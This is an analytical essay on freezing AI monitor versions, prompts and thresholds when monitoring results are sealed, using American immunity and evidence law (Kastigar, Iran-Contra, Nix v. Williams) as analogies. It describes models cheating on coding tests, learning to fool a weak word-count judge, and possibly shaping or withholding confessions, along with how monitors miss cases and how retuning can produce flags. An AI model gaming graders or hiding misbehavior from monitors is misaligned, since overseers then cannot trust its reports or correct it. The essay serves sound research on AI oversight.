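# Freezing AI monitor versions, prompts and thresholds when monitoring results are sealed

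## Monitoring results, confessions and what a seal leaves open

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, run monitors, which are automated systems that read a model's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal activations and score them for misbehavior. More recently, developers have begun training models to report their own misbehavior in what are called confessions. A developer that promises a model that an honest confession will not count against it may still want to act on the misbehavior, and may say that its monitors had already found it. Whether to believe the developer depends on what the monitors had recorded before the confession.

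The obvious remedy is for the developer to seal its monitoring results, fixing them at a date others can verify so that any later change is visible. But those results depend on many earlier choices, including the monitor's version, prompt and threshold. A developer that seals only the results can later use the model's confession to build a monitor that finds what the model admitted. How easily it can do so depends on how monitors work.

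### From transcript to flag

A transcript is the record of one conversation or task. Three kinds of monitor are in common use. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built all three to spot conversations where a model's answer could lead to serious harm.

Their trained classifier began as an ordinary language model. They replaced the final layer, which picks the next word, with a small layer that outputs a classification, then retrained the whole model on labelled examples.

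An activation probe is a much smaller monitor. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or word fragment. The probe takes the activations from a single layer (in the main experiments, layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B), combines them across the text and turns the result into a score, σ(f(A)). A is the table of activations, f is a small function fitted in training, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Because the monitored model has already computed the activations, running a probe takes about a millionth of the computation needed to run a separate language model.

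The remaining kind of monitor is a language model given a prompt (written instructions) but no special training. McKenzie and colleagues gave it the text with two possible continuations, one in which the conversation is rated high-stakes and one in which it is rated low-stakes, and turned their relative likelihood into a score.

A score becomes a flag when it passes a threshold. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) set a threshold for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the one that minimized a weighted sum of errors on a validation set. A false alarm on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a legitimate security question 2. These weights reflect a judgment about which mistakes are worse, and other weights that are equally easy to defend would produce a different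 threshold.

Monitors normally miss some cases at any workable threshold. When McKenzie and colleagues held the false-alarm rate (the share of innocent cases that a monitor flags) to 1%, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. So a confession will often reveal something that the developer's monitors scored below the threshold.

Some monitors have no visible threshold. Kramár and colleagues define a prompted monitor as a prompt and a language model that together return yes or no directly. The wording of the prompt then determines how readily the monitor flags something. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 examples, half misbehavior and half benign. Asking a monitor to quote evidence for its verdict made it miss fewer open safety violations but sharply increased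 false alarms on that kind of case. Across the 22 models, lower miss rates tended to go with higher false-alarm rates (correlation −0.54).

Implementation settings that seem minor can matter just as much. In the DeepMind experiments, a probe that took a weighted average over all the words of a prompt missed 88% of attacks buried in very long prompts and raised no false alarms on harmless long ones. A probe trained in the same style but scored by its highest-scoring words missed none of those attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless prompts. A seal that recorded only "attention probe, threshold 0.80" would not show which probe was used.

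### Confession training and the promise behind it

In reinforcement learning, a model's outputs earn numerical rewards, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI adds a second output. After the model has answered, a system message asks it to report which instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and where it was unsure. A judge model rewards this report only for honesty. The report does not affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on a programming test keeps any reward it got by cheating and earns more for admitting it. They compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in.

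OpenAI's researchers expect models to confess honestly because honesty should be the easiest way to score well. Suppose a model's program has a 10% chance of passing the tests properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so that cheating scores better on average. In the confession, even if a lie would get past the judge half the time, an admission scores better if the judge can verify it more than half the time. In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words, and the judge caught fewer and fewer of these failures. Confessions scored by the same weak judge grew more accurate and came close to 100%. Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) reports an average 4.4% chance that a model breaks an instruction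 and then fails to confess.

Part of the explanation is that an admission is easy to check, because the confession identifies a fault and the judge need not search the whole answer for one. This also makes confessions hard to combine with seals, since they show a developer exactly where to aim a monitor.

OpenAI promises only that nothing in a confession counts against the model "during training". The method guarantees this mechanically, because the confession's score never enters the reward for the main answer. But OpenAI also presents confessions as a tool for monitoring deployed models, and the training rule doesn't stop a company that reads a deployed model's admission from retraining, restricting or withdrawing the model. OpenAI does not make the much larger promise not to use a confession against the model at all, or not to use anything the confession led to. That promise would be closer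 to the protection American law gives a witness who testifies under immunity, and it would require sealed monitoring results.

It may also affect whether models confess. In *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a discussion of the January post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter imagined a judge with a 0.1% chance of noticing subtle tampering unaided and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest account of it. With those probabilities, a model does better by staying silent, even in training. A reply conceded that models with long-term goals might try to shape their confessions if they know that people monitor them. For such a model, what happens after the confession presumably matters most.

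A model may want proof and not just a promise, because it has good reason to distrust people, as *Being honest with AIs*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues. People control what a model remembers and sees, and they routinely test models on invented situations, so an offer of leniency could be another test. The essay lists situations in which developers should still be able to make believable promises. In AI welfare research, for example, they should be able to assure a model that people won't use what it discloses against it in certain ways.

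Researchers' record of honoring deals with AI models is mixed so far. Redwood's essay criticizes an experiment in the "sleeper agents" study, in which researchers put a model in a situation much like a deal and did not follow through even when it confessed. The essay is more favorable toward a later experiment, in which Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal to reveal its misalignment and kept the main commitments. Its proposed remedies include public commitments, which future models would see in their training data, and write-ups of past cases in which developers kept their word.

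The essay's author knows of no cryptographic scheme that would let a language model verify a secret key in its own computation, without outside tools. A model would presumably have the same difficulty checking a seal. People outside the company would have to check it, and a model could learn from others that seals usually pass such checks. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* mostly agrees that credible promises are a key bottleneck, though it rates the problem as more tractable. It suggests favoring deals that people can verifiably complete in the near term. A sealed record seems to fit, since an outsider can open it soon after the confession.

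### What it means to seal a result

A *hash* is a short string of characters computed from a file. Anyone who runs the same hash function on the same file gets the same hash, and changing a single comma produces a different one. A hash can therefore show that a file has not changed, but not when someone made the file or whether its contents are true.

A *commitment* is a published value that binds its maker to a hidden file without revealing it. It is commonly a hash of the file together with a secret random value. When the developer discloses the file and the random value, anyone can check them against the commitment.

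A *sealed result* is a record of monitor output that the developer has fixed at a provable date, so that others can detect later changes. Proof of the date has to come from something outside the developer's control, such as a public log or a third party's receipt. Here, the date also has to fall before the confession.

Sealing a monitor's output does not freeze the monitor. A *frozen monitor* keeps the weights (the numbers fitted in training), prompt, settings, code and threshold it had on the sealing date. *Retuning* is any later change to the weights, prompt, settings or threshold. A *manifest* lists everything needed to run a frozen monitor again, with a hash for each item.

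Two further terms come from American evidence law. The first, *independent source*, is the claim that the developer actually obtained its evidence without relying on the confession. The claim is strong if the monitor flagged the transcript and the developer sealed that flag before the model confessed.

A developer that claims *inevitable discovery* concedes that it learned of the misbehavior from the confession but argues that it would have found out anyway. A sealed file cannot record an event that did not happen, so this claim always needs further evidence, for example that a review was already planned or under way.

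### A transcript that scored 0.71

How well a seal guards against later changes depends on what it covers. Suppose a developer runs a monitor over 10,000 transcripts, and the monitor flags the 60 that score above the threshold of 0.80. The developer seals the results but not the threshold. A week later, the model confesses to misbehavior in a transcript that had scored 0.71. The developer lowers the threshold to 0.70, which flags 210 transcripts, including that one, and announces that its monitoring had picked up the case independently.

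| What the developer sealed | What an outsider can tell | What an outsider cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Flags only | The transcript was not among the 60. A later list of 210 is not the sealed list. | How close the transcript came. Whether the 150 additional flags reflect a lower threshold, a new prompt or a new monitor. |
| Flags, with scores for all 10,000 | The transcript had scored 0.71 before the confession. A threshold of 0.70 catches it along with 149 others that the monitor had not flagged. | Whether the monitor that the developer describes produced the scores, and how it would score a transcript from outside the batch. |
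| Scores with the full configuration | All of the above. A re-run, with access to the monitor and the stored transcripts, can check that this monitor gives 0.71 and that the threshold in force was 0.80. | Whether anyone would have looked below 0.80 without the confession. Whether the developer had sealed other monitors too. |

Sealed scores are useful evidence even without the monitor's configuration. If the transcript had scored 0.93, and the seal provably predates the confession, then the confession cannot have influenced the score, however the developer produced it. But the score means little unless one knows what produced it, because a monitor that gives half of all transcripts more than 0.90 would probably have flagged this one too. The configuration also matters if the developer wants to score a transcript that the original run left out or say what its existing monitor would have done.

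Even the fullest of these seals is not enough for the developer here, because it shows that the monitor did not flag the transcript. Unless someone had followed up the 0.71 score, the developer cannot claim an independent source and has to argue inevitable discovery. The sealed numbers weaken that argument, because reading everything above 0.70 means reading three and a half times as many transcripts, and the developer had chosen not to. Its position would be much stronger if, before the confession, it had also sealed a standing instruction that reviewers read the 250 highest-scoring transcripts every month. The confessed transcript ranks between 61st and 210th, so it would have been among them.

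### Trying variants until one fires

Moving a threshold is a crude form of retuning that leaves the scores unchanged, but a developer can also change the scores. McKenzie and colleagues improved a probe noticeably by training it further on 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would be used. A developer with a confession to learn from could do the same in an afternoon. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 different random starting points, or seeds, and kept the one that did best on the validation examples. This is sound engineering, but it leaves 99 near-equivalent probes that someone could reconsider later.

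Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to monitor code for safety and permission violations. Its miss rate on that category fell from 59% to 0%, with a false-alarm rate of 3%, but it then missed 86% of cases in another category, in which a model games the wording of a coding task. Training a monitor on what a confession revealed could plausibly produce one that scores very well on the confessed kind of misbehavior but has become worse at catching other kinds.

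No ill will is needed. A team that learns of a miss will naturally try to fix the monitor, and somewhere among the fixes will be one that flags the transcript. How much should that flag count for? Suppose the transcript was in fact innocent, and that each of 20 monitor variants would flag an innocent transcript 5% of the time, independently of the rest. The chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance that at least one flags it is therefore

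1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

A developer who reports only the variant that fired would present a false alarm as a finding almost two times in three.

Real variants are not independent, which lowers the figure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they share a developer or base architecture. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten language-model judges pick the better of two answers. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. For two judges that differed only in training seed, the correlation was 0.36 to 0.39, which is closer to what we would expect from retuned versions of one monitor.

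The beta-binomial distribution, a common model for correlated yes-or-no events, gives a rough sense of the effect's size. If each of 20 variants has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% when the variants are independent, about 31% at a correlation of 0.21, and about 22% at 0.37. It would be 5% if the variants always agreed. Even 22% is more than four times the error rate the developer would quote. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for any real monitor, because picking the better answer is a different task from spotting misbehavior.

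The calculation also omits an effect in the opposite direction, because it assumes the developer picks variants blindly. A developer who has read the confession knows which transcript has to score high and roughly why, and can design variants to produce that score.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much a free choice of configuration can change results in another field, social science. They repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published studies with 18 language models and several wordings of each prompt, then used the labels to test for differences between groups of texts. In 94.4% of the comparisons where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. They add that nobody could reliably tell an honest analysis from a manipulated one afterwards.

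None of these works is about sealed monitors. OpenAI writes about training, Redwood Research about promises, and the others about detection, judging or social science. None of them tests whether their findings carry over from one setting to another, for example from prompt wording in political science to a company's claim about a confession. The basic worry seems fairly safe to carry over, because in both settings someone could choose the model, prompt and threshold after seeing the answer. The size of the effect for a working misbehavior monitor is unknown.

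Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their configuration in advance and report every combination they tried. The second recommendation applies even to a developer with a sound, well-dated seal. If the developer sealed 20 monitors before the confession and afterwards opens only the one that flagged the transcript, the 64% or 22% figure applies again, even without any retuning.

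## Evidence filed before immunized testimony: the Iran-Contra prosecutions

When the American government compels a witness to describe his own crimes under a grant of immunity and later charges him, prosecutors must prove that their evidence did not come from that testimony. In the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, prosecutors prepared for this by sealing their evidence before two central figures testified. An appeals court still set aside both men's convictions because other witnesses had since heard the immunized testimony.

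### The burden on the prosecution

The Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution bars the government from forcing anyone to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. The government can still compel testimony if it grants immunity that protects the witness from self-incrimination. Transactional immunity, the broader kind, bars any prosecution for the offenses the testimony relates to. Use and derivative-use immunity, the narrower kind, allows prosecution as long as the government does not use the testimony or anything learned from it, directly or indirectly.

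In 1971 Charles Kastigar refused to testify before a grand jury under the narrower kind of immunity, arguing that it protected him less than silence would. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him and upheld the narrower immunity, but put a heavy burden on prosecutors. Once a defendant shows that he testified under immunity, prosecutors must do more than rebut particular accusations. They must prove that all the evidence they want to use has a source "wholly independent of the compelled testimony". They may not use the testimony even as a lead to other evidence. The aim is to leave both sides roughly where they would have been if the witness had stayed silent.

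Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, partly because only the prosecutors know how they got their evidence. A defendant who suspects that they used his testimony as a lead has little chance of proving it, so Marshall thought they could in practice meet their burden by mere assertion. Even an honest prosecutor could not be sure that none of the hundreds of people working on an investigation had used the testimony.

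Written records are the usual answer to this worry. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Steps to Avoid Taint*, an archived page of guidance, lists three precautions ("taint" is the lawyers' word for the influence of immunized testimony on other evidence):

1. Before the witness testifies, the prosecutor puts a signed and dated memorandum on file. It summarizes the existing evidence against the witness, with the date and source of that evidence.
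2. The prosecutor makes sure that there is a verbatim record of the testimony, and keeps it in a secure place where staff document all access.
3. After the testimony, the prosecutor records the date and source of any new evidence about the witness.

The memorandum shows what evidence the government already had, the access record shows who could have learned something from the testimony, and the later entries let a court examine new evidence piece by piece. But the memorandum sits in the prosecutor's own file, so a court has only the prosecutor's word for its date. And because it only summarizes the evidence, it may not show exactly what each witness would have said on the stand the day it was written. The Iran-Contra prosecutors dealt well with the dating problem by filing their evidence before the immunized testimony, but their case failed because of the gap in the record of what witnesses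 would have said.

### Walsh's sealed files

In November 1986 the public learned that the United States had secretly sold weapons to Iran and that officials had diverted some of the proceeds to the Contras, rebels in Nicaragua. A panel of judges appointed Lawrence Walsh as Independent Counsel, a prosecutor from outside the Justice Department. Congress was running its own investigation and wanted testimony from Oliver North, the National Security Council aide at the center of both operations, and John Poindexter, who had been national security adviser. Both refused to testify voluntarily, and congressional leaders told Walsh that they would probably grant immunity to the central figures.

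According to the Office of Independent Counsel's *History of the Investigation*, part of Walsh's final report, Walsh doubled his staff and negotiated a delay with the congressional committees. On March 24, 1987, the committees agreed not to vote on immunity for North before June 4 or question him in public before June 23. Each of Walsh's teams began filing its case summaries, draft indictments, witness leads and trial exhibits under seal with the federal court in Washington. The office called this "canning". The court's receipt of the files let others confirm that the teams had written them by then, without relying on Walsh's word.

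He also split his office so that a small group could follow the hearings and shield everyone else from the immunized testimony. The trial lawyers were not allowed to watch it or read about it, and the office kept a file of accidental exposures. North testified for six days in July 1987, live on national television and radio.

The sealed files could not include the Swiss bank records that Walsh needed for the main conspiracy charge, because those records arrived only in November, four months after North had testified. But the Justice Department had requested them the previous December, and a request dated before the testimony is good evidence that the testimony did not lead prosecutors to the document.

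In May 1989 a jury convicted North on three of twelve counts. Another jury convicted Poindexter of five felonies the following year.

### What the witnesses had heard

In the first appeal, *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990), the D.C. Circuit ruled against Walsh by two votes to one. The judges accepted that his staff had shielded themselves well, and they let stand the finding that he had independent leads to his witnesses. They objected that the trial judge, Gerhard Gesell, had asked how the prosecutors found each witness but not whether North's testimony had changed what the witness said.

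Many witnesses had followed North's testimony closely. A senior Justice Department official watched it in his office because he led a team preparing the Attorney General to testify. The Attorney General then appeared before the grand jury seven times. A CIA lawyer, who was helping the agency's employees prepare, taped most of the testimony, obtained transcripts and annotated them.

The most troubling witness was Robert McFarlane, Poindexter's predecessor as national security adviser and a key witness for the prosecution. He testified to Congress before North did, then asked to come back after hearing North's testimony. When he returned, he revised his account and recalled things he had not remembered the first time. He later testified at North's trial, and nobody tried to find out how much of that testimony came from what he had heard North say.

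Judge Gesell knew that immunized testimony had refreshed many witnesses' memories. He saw no violation as long as they testified truthfully, and he instructed them to testify only from personal knowledge. The appeals court rejected both points. It held that the law forbids "use" of immunized testimony, and that an accurate statement can still be a use. It also held that witnesses could not reliably separate what they had always known from what they had learned from North.

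The judges explained the problem by imagining a witness who had seen something important, completely forgotten it, and remembered it only when he heard the defendant's immunized testimony from the gallery. Prosecutors knew of him before that testimony, and everything he now says may be true and drawn from his own memory. But he could not have said it without hearing the defendant testify.

Walsh pointed to his canned files, but the court could not tell what part they had played. North's lawyer said at oral argument that the sealed witness interviews had gone back to Walsh's office for safekeeping and that Judge Gesell had never considered them. Walsh's side did not really dispute this. The files could have shown what some witnesses had said before North testified, but apparently nobody had compared those statements with what the witnesses said afterwards.

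### Line by line

The court sent the case back for a hearing that would go witness by witness and, if necessary, "line-by-line and item-by-item". The prosecution had to show that neither the witnesses nor the lawyers questioning them had used the immunized testimony at all. It only had to show this by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, but it had to do so for every witness and every item of evidence.

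Under the opinion, the prosecution could do so by showing either that the witness had never been exposed to North's testimony or that prosecutors had recorded all of the disputed testimony before the exposure. Testimony that met neither condition had to be excluded. If the jury had already heard it, North would get a new trial, and if the grand jury had relied on it, the court would have to dismiss the indictment. Neither remedy applied if the error was harmless beyond a reasonable doubt.

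Walsh asked for a rehearing, and in November the judges issued a further opinion in *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990). They explained that "canning" a witness's testimony, or recording it before he was exposed to the immunized testimony, was optional. If the prosecution used such a record to show that the exposure had not affected him, it would be up to the defendant to challenge that. A witness who had seen only a newspaper headline might also be acceptable. But even a witness who testifies purely from memory can be a problem, the judges said, if hearing the immunized testimony led him to come forward.

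The 1991 hearing lasted two days. According to the Office of Independent Counsel's *United States v. Oliver L. North*, the chapter on the case in Walsh's report, McFarlane testified that North's testimony had "colored" his own. Walsh agreed to drop the remaining charges.

Poindexter's case suggests that holding a hearing is not enough either. *United States v. Poindexter* (1989), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, records that his trial judge had ordered two on this issue. In *US v. Poindexter* (1992), the D.C. Circuit nevertheless reversed all five convictions because Walsh had not proved that the prosecution made no use of Poindexter's compelled testimony.

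### Is the standard too strict?

Chief Judge Patricia Wald, who dissented in North's appeal, thought the majority's procedure made it "virtually impossible" to try anyone whom Congress had immunized. On rehearing, in *United States v. Oliver L. North*, she added that her colleagues had in effect turned limited immunity into broad transactional immunity. She worried that witnesses sympathetic to a defendant could deliberately watch his testimony to make their own unusable. Walsh similarly warned in the Office of Independent Counsel's *Concluding Observations* that immunity grants in such highly publicized cases would probably rule out prosecution.

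The majority replied that prosecutors had more options than this suggests. They could try to keep their witnesses away from the testimony, and the judges knew of no effort by Walsh to stop government officials from watching it. They could also record what witnesses knew before the testimony, starting with anyone likely to sabotage the case. If prosecution still became impossible, the majority said, that was a consequence for Congress to consider before granting immunity, and it did not justify limiting the defendant's rights.

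In a law review note from the same year, *Nonevidentiary Use of Compelled Testimony and the Increased Likelihood of Conviction*, Keenan also disputes that a heavy burden amounts to full immunity. He discusses the case of Pantone, who gave immunized testimony, with the prosecutor in the room, between his first trial and a retrial on the same charge. An appeals court still accepted that the government had not used the testimony, because the transcript of the first trial would have exposed any change in the government's evidence or strategy.

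Both of Walsh's main convictions were overturned, so the critics have a point, at least about famous defendants and human witnesses. Even a less prominent case can take a great deal of work. In the later prosecution of guards from the security company Blackwater, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia spent three weeks on the question and heard 25 witnesses, including the entire prosecution team. But Pantone's case suggests that the burden is much lighter when the evidence can be compared with a complete record made before the testimony. A developer can create such a record for an automated monitor with fairly little effort.

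### The monitor as an exposed witness

In the earlier example, a developer's model confessed to misbehavior in a transcript that had scored 0.71, below the threshold of 0.80. The Justice Department's three steps apply fairly directly. The developer seals its flags and scores before the confession, as Walsh did with his evidence before the immunized testimony. It stores the confession securely and logs every person and automated system that reads it. Afterwards, it keeps a dated record of each new monitoring run and each change to a monitor.

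The monitor is in McFarlane's position. Before the confession, it gave the transcript 0.71. Suppose engineers who have read the confession then add a few training examples, and the monitor now gives the transcript 0.93. The new score may well be more accurate, since the model did misbehave. By the appeals court's reasoning, its accuracy doesn't matter, because the developer would not have had the higher score without the confession.

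Keeping the confession away from the people who decide what happens to the model would not help either. Walsh's trial lawyers had heard almost nothing of North's testimony, but their witnesses still brought it into the courtroom. At an AI company, the monitoring team could read the confession, or an automated process could add confessed transcripts to the monitor's training data without anyone reading the confession.

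Unlike a witness, a monitor can be copied before any of this happens. In 1991 prosecutors could not question McFarlane as he had been before he heard North. They could only look up what he had said at the time, which was limited to the questions someone had thought to ask. A frozen monitor can score the same transcript again, or one it has never processed, and the developer can compare its scores with those of the retuned version. Like the transcript in Pantone's case, the comparison would show what had changed since the confession, and it would do so for each transcript separately. The developer could also keep improving its working monitor, as long as it kept the frozen copy.

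Freezing the monitor keeps a confession from affecting its scores, but not from affecting which transcripts the developer checks. Suppose the transcript covered by the confession was not in the sealed batch, and the developer runs the frozen monitor on it a day after the confession. It scores 0.93. The confession led the developer to that transcript, and *Kastigar* forbids using immunized testimony as a lead. The developer could then only claim inevitable discovery.

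The confession might also affect what the developer does with a flag it already had. Suppose the transcript was one of the 60 that the monitor flagged before the confession, but nobody had read them. The model then confesses, and the developer retrains it, citing the sealed flag. The flag is evidence independent of the confession, but the developer may have acted on it only because the model confessed.

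Lawyers call this nonevidentiary use, and American courts disagree about it. Some have barred prosecutors from using immunized testimony even to decide whether to bring charges or to plan their questions, while others have looked only at the evidence itself. The D.C. Circuit left the question open because Walsh's staff had heard too little of the testimony to make significant use of it. Keenan argues that anything that makes a conviction more likely should count as use. If a developer tells a model that it won't use a confession at all, the stricter reading seems natural, and the developer would need to record how it decides which flags to follow up.

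### Where the comparison breaks down

The Fifth Amendment protects people, so these rules apply to an AI model only by analogy. The D.C. Circuit noted in North's case that the privilege does not extend to consequences outside criminal law, such as civil suits, public disgrace or losing a job. Retraining a model or withdrawing it from service looks more like dismissal than a prison sentence, so a promise that copied the legal rule word for word might not protect the model from anything that could happen to it. A developer would have to say which consequences its promise covered.

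The rules are strict because the government forces the witness to speak under threat of jail for contempt. A model that confesses because training rewarded honest confessions is in a different position, although how different is debatable. A court can exclude evidence and let a guilty defendant go free, but a company that learns from a confession that its model has been tampering with safety tests can hardly leave the model running unchanged. The company might reasonably promise less than *Kastigar* requires, for example by reserving the right to fix dangerous behavior however it learned of it. It would then not need to claim that its monitors had caught the behavior first.

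The largest gap may be that nobody represents the model. North had lawyers, and the appeals court insisted on a hearing where they could challenge the prosecution's account, rather than accept a judge's private review of the documents. Marshall's objection applies even more strongly to an AI developer, which holds the confession, the monitor, the stored transcripts and the logs. Someone outside the company would have to do the work of North's lawyers, with enough access to run the frozen monitor and check the developer's records of who had read the confession and when.

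## A search already under way: Nix v. Williams

A developer that first scans a transcript after reading the model's confession has to argue that it would have found the misbehavior anyway. American courts let prosecutors make the same argument about evidence that police obtained unlawfully. The leading case is *Nix v. Williams* (1984), in which a murder suspect led detectives to the body after 200 volunteers had spent hours on a search that was moving toward it. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the volunteers would have found the body, largely because of what they had done before the suspect agreed to help.

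### Two hundred volunteers in Iowa

On December 24, 1968, ten-year-old Pamela Powers disappeared from a YMCA building in Des Moines. Shortly afterwards, witnesses saw Robert Williams carry a large bundle to his car. The car turned up the next day in Davenport, 160 miles to the east. Some of the girl's clothes were found at a highway rest stop near Grinnell, between the two cities. Police concluded that Williams had probably left her between Des Moines and the rest stop.

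The search began at about 10 a.m. on December 26. A state agent named Ruxlow had drawn grids on the highway maps of two counties, divided the volunteers into teams of four to six, and assigned each team a part of the grid. The teams moved west along Interstate 80, covering several miles on either side. Their instructions were to check roads, ditches, culverts, abandoned farm buildings and anywhere else that could hide a small child.

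Williams had meanwhile surrendered in Davenport, and police had promised not to question him on the drive back to Des Moines. On the way, a detective told him that snow was coming, that he alone knew where the body was, and that the girl's parents deserved to give her a Christian burial. Williams eventually agreed to lead them to the body, and the officers in charge suspended the search at about 3 p.m. The body lay beside a culvert in Polk County, the next county west, two and a half miles from where one search team had stopped. According to testimony, the volunteers would have needed another three to five hours to reach it.

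In 1977 the Supreme Court held that the detective had in effect interrogated Williams without his lawyer, and Williams's conviction was overturned. At a second trial, prosecutors left out his statements and the fact that he had led police to the body. They still used the body and the medical tests on it, and a jury convicted him again.

### Facts that others can check

The U.S. Supreme Court allowed this. It reasoned that police misconduct should leave the prosecution in the same position as if it had never happened, and that excluding a body volunteers would have found within hours would leave the prosecution worse off. Prosecutors did not need to show that the detective had acted in good faith, but they had to prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that lawful means would have led to the same discovery. The Court saw no need for a stricter standard, because such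 a finding rests on "demonstrated historical facts capable of ready verification or impeachment".

The evidence in this case was good but incomplete. Ruxlow had drawn grids for only two counties, and the body was in a third, Polk County. He had obtained a map of Polk and testified that he would have marked it the same way. Williams's lawyers called this a "*post hoc* rationalization". The courts that heard Ruxlow believed him, and it is hard to imagine police giving up the search for a murdered child at a county line. Still, the plan for Polk, which mattered most, consisted of an unmarked map and what Ruxlow said in court more than eight years later.

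Justice William Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, accepted the doctrine but dissented over the standard of proof. Inevitable discovery requires a court to decide what would have happened, while a finding of an independent source rests on what police actually did. Brennan thought this difference called for "clear and convincing" evidence, a stricter standard than preponderance. Justice John Paul Stevens considered preponderance enough. He reasoned that the prosecution had to resolve with proof the uncertainty the police had created, and here it could point to a search that was already under way when the detective broke the rules.

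For decades the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, generally required less than the Supreme Court did, only a "reasonable probability" of discovery. It took that standard from a 1980 decision by another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit. The full Eleventh Circuit has since adopted the preponderance standard, according to The Federal Docket's *United States v. Latecia Watkins* (2021).

Brennan's argument seems stronger when applied to an AI developer than it was in the Iowa case. Two hundred volunteers knew where they had searched and could have contradicted Ruxlow. A company's monitoring plan may have no witnesses outside the company, so an outsider has good reason to ask for stricter proof or for records that the company could not have written later.

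### The warehouse in South Boston

Four years later, the Court considered evidence that agents had actually found twice. In April 1983, federal agents investigating a drug ring forced their way into a South Boston warehouse without a warrant and saw bales that turned out to contain marijuana. They left and, about eight hours after the break-in, obtained a warrant without mentioning that they had already been inside. They then went back and seized 270 bales.

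In *Murray v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held 4–3 that the second search could be an independent source even though the agents already knew what was inside. It would not be one if what they had seen had prompted them to seek the warrant or had influenced the magistrate who issued it. The trial judge had not explicitly found that the agents would have sought a warrant anyway, so the Court sent the case back for a decision on that point.

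Broadly, independent source depends on what did happen and inevitable discovery on what would have happened. *Murray* shows that independent source can also involve a hypothetical, though a much smaller one. The agents in *Murray* did search under a warrant, and the only doubt was why they had asked for it, whereas in *Williams* nobody ever searched the last two and a half miles.

Marshall dissented again. Before breaking in, the agents had not begun or discussed a warrant application. The same team carried out both searches, and only its members could testify about what they had intended. Marshall wanted verifiable facts of the kind *Nix* had called for. Justice Antonin Scalia replied for the majority that judges did not have to believe officers' implausible assurances.

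### The same two questions about a monitor

In its simplest form, independent source depends on whether the monitor flagged this transcript before the confession, which a sealed and dated flag shows. Inevitable discovery depends on whether a monitor that the developer had already fixed and scheduled to read this transcript would have flagged it.

A frozen monitor's score shows how the monitor rates a transcript, but not that anyone would have run the monitor on it. In an earlier example, the transcript was missing from the sealed batch, and the frozen monitor gave it 0.93 the day after the confession. If the developer stores a million transcripts a month and scans 10,000 of them at random, that transcript had a 1% chance of being scanned, however high it would have scored.

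The Iowa search suggests what else the developer would need.

| What the claim depends on | Evidence in *Nix* | What a developer should have sealed before the confession |
|---|---|---|
| The search would have continued | A search in progress, and testimony that it would have resumed | A schedule of scans with dates |
| It would have covered the right place | Grids for two counties and an unmarked map of the third | A list of the transcripts due for scanning, or an exact rule for choosing them |
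| The searchers would have noticed | Instructions to check culverts, and a body beside one | The frozen monitor and its threshold |
| Someone would have followed it up | Nobody disputed this | A rule for who reviews flags, in what order and by when |

The last row hardly mattered in Iowa, because a volunteer who found a child's body would have told the police at once. A monitor's flag means only that a score passed a threshold. Someone has to read the transcript and recognize the misbehavior. If the reviewers were months behind or skipped most flags, the developer might never have learned of the misbehavior.

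These uncertainties multiply. Suppose there was a 90% chance that a scan would have reached the transcript and that the monitor would certainly have flagged it. Suppose also that a reviewer would have opened the flag with 80% probability and, having opened it, recognized the misbehavior with 70% probability. The chance of discovery is then

0.9 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50.

Each step was likely, but the whole claim only just passes the preponderance test and would surely fail Brennan's. A sealed schedule and transcript list can raise the 90% to nearly 100%, and a rule that reviewers read every flag can do the same for the 80%. The 70% is harder to improve with paperwork. The developer could mix the transcript in with other flagged transcripts, give them to reviewers who know nothing of the confession, and see whether they spot the problem.

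The second row of the table can be checked even if the developer samples transcripts at random. The developer could hash each transcript together with a secret value sealed in advance, and scan those whose hash ends in two zeros (about 1 in 256 in the usual hexadecimal notation). Once the developer reveals the secret value, anyone with a transcript can check whether that transcript was due for a scan.

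Showing that discovery was probable may not be enough without such records. *Third Circuit Underscores Importance of Police Policies and Procedures in Precedential Decision*, by the law firm Post & Schell, describes a case about cocaine found in a backpack in the trunk of a car. The appeals court thought police would probably have found the drugs when they inventoried the car, but it refused to call the discovery inevitable because the government had offered no evidence of the state police's rules for opening closed containers. A developer that says it "normally" scans transcripts like this one is in much the same position.

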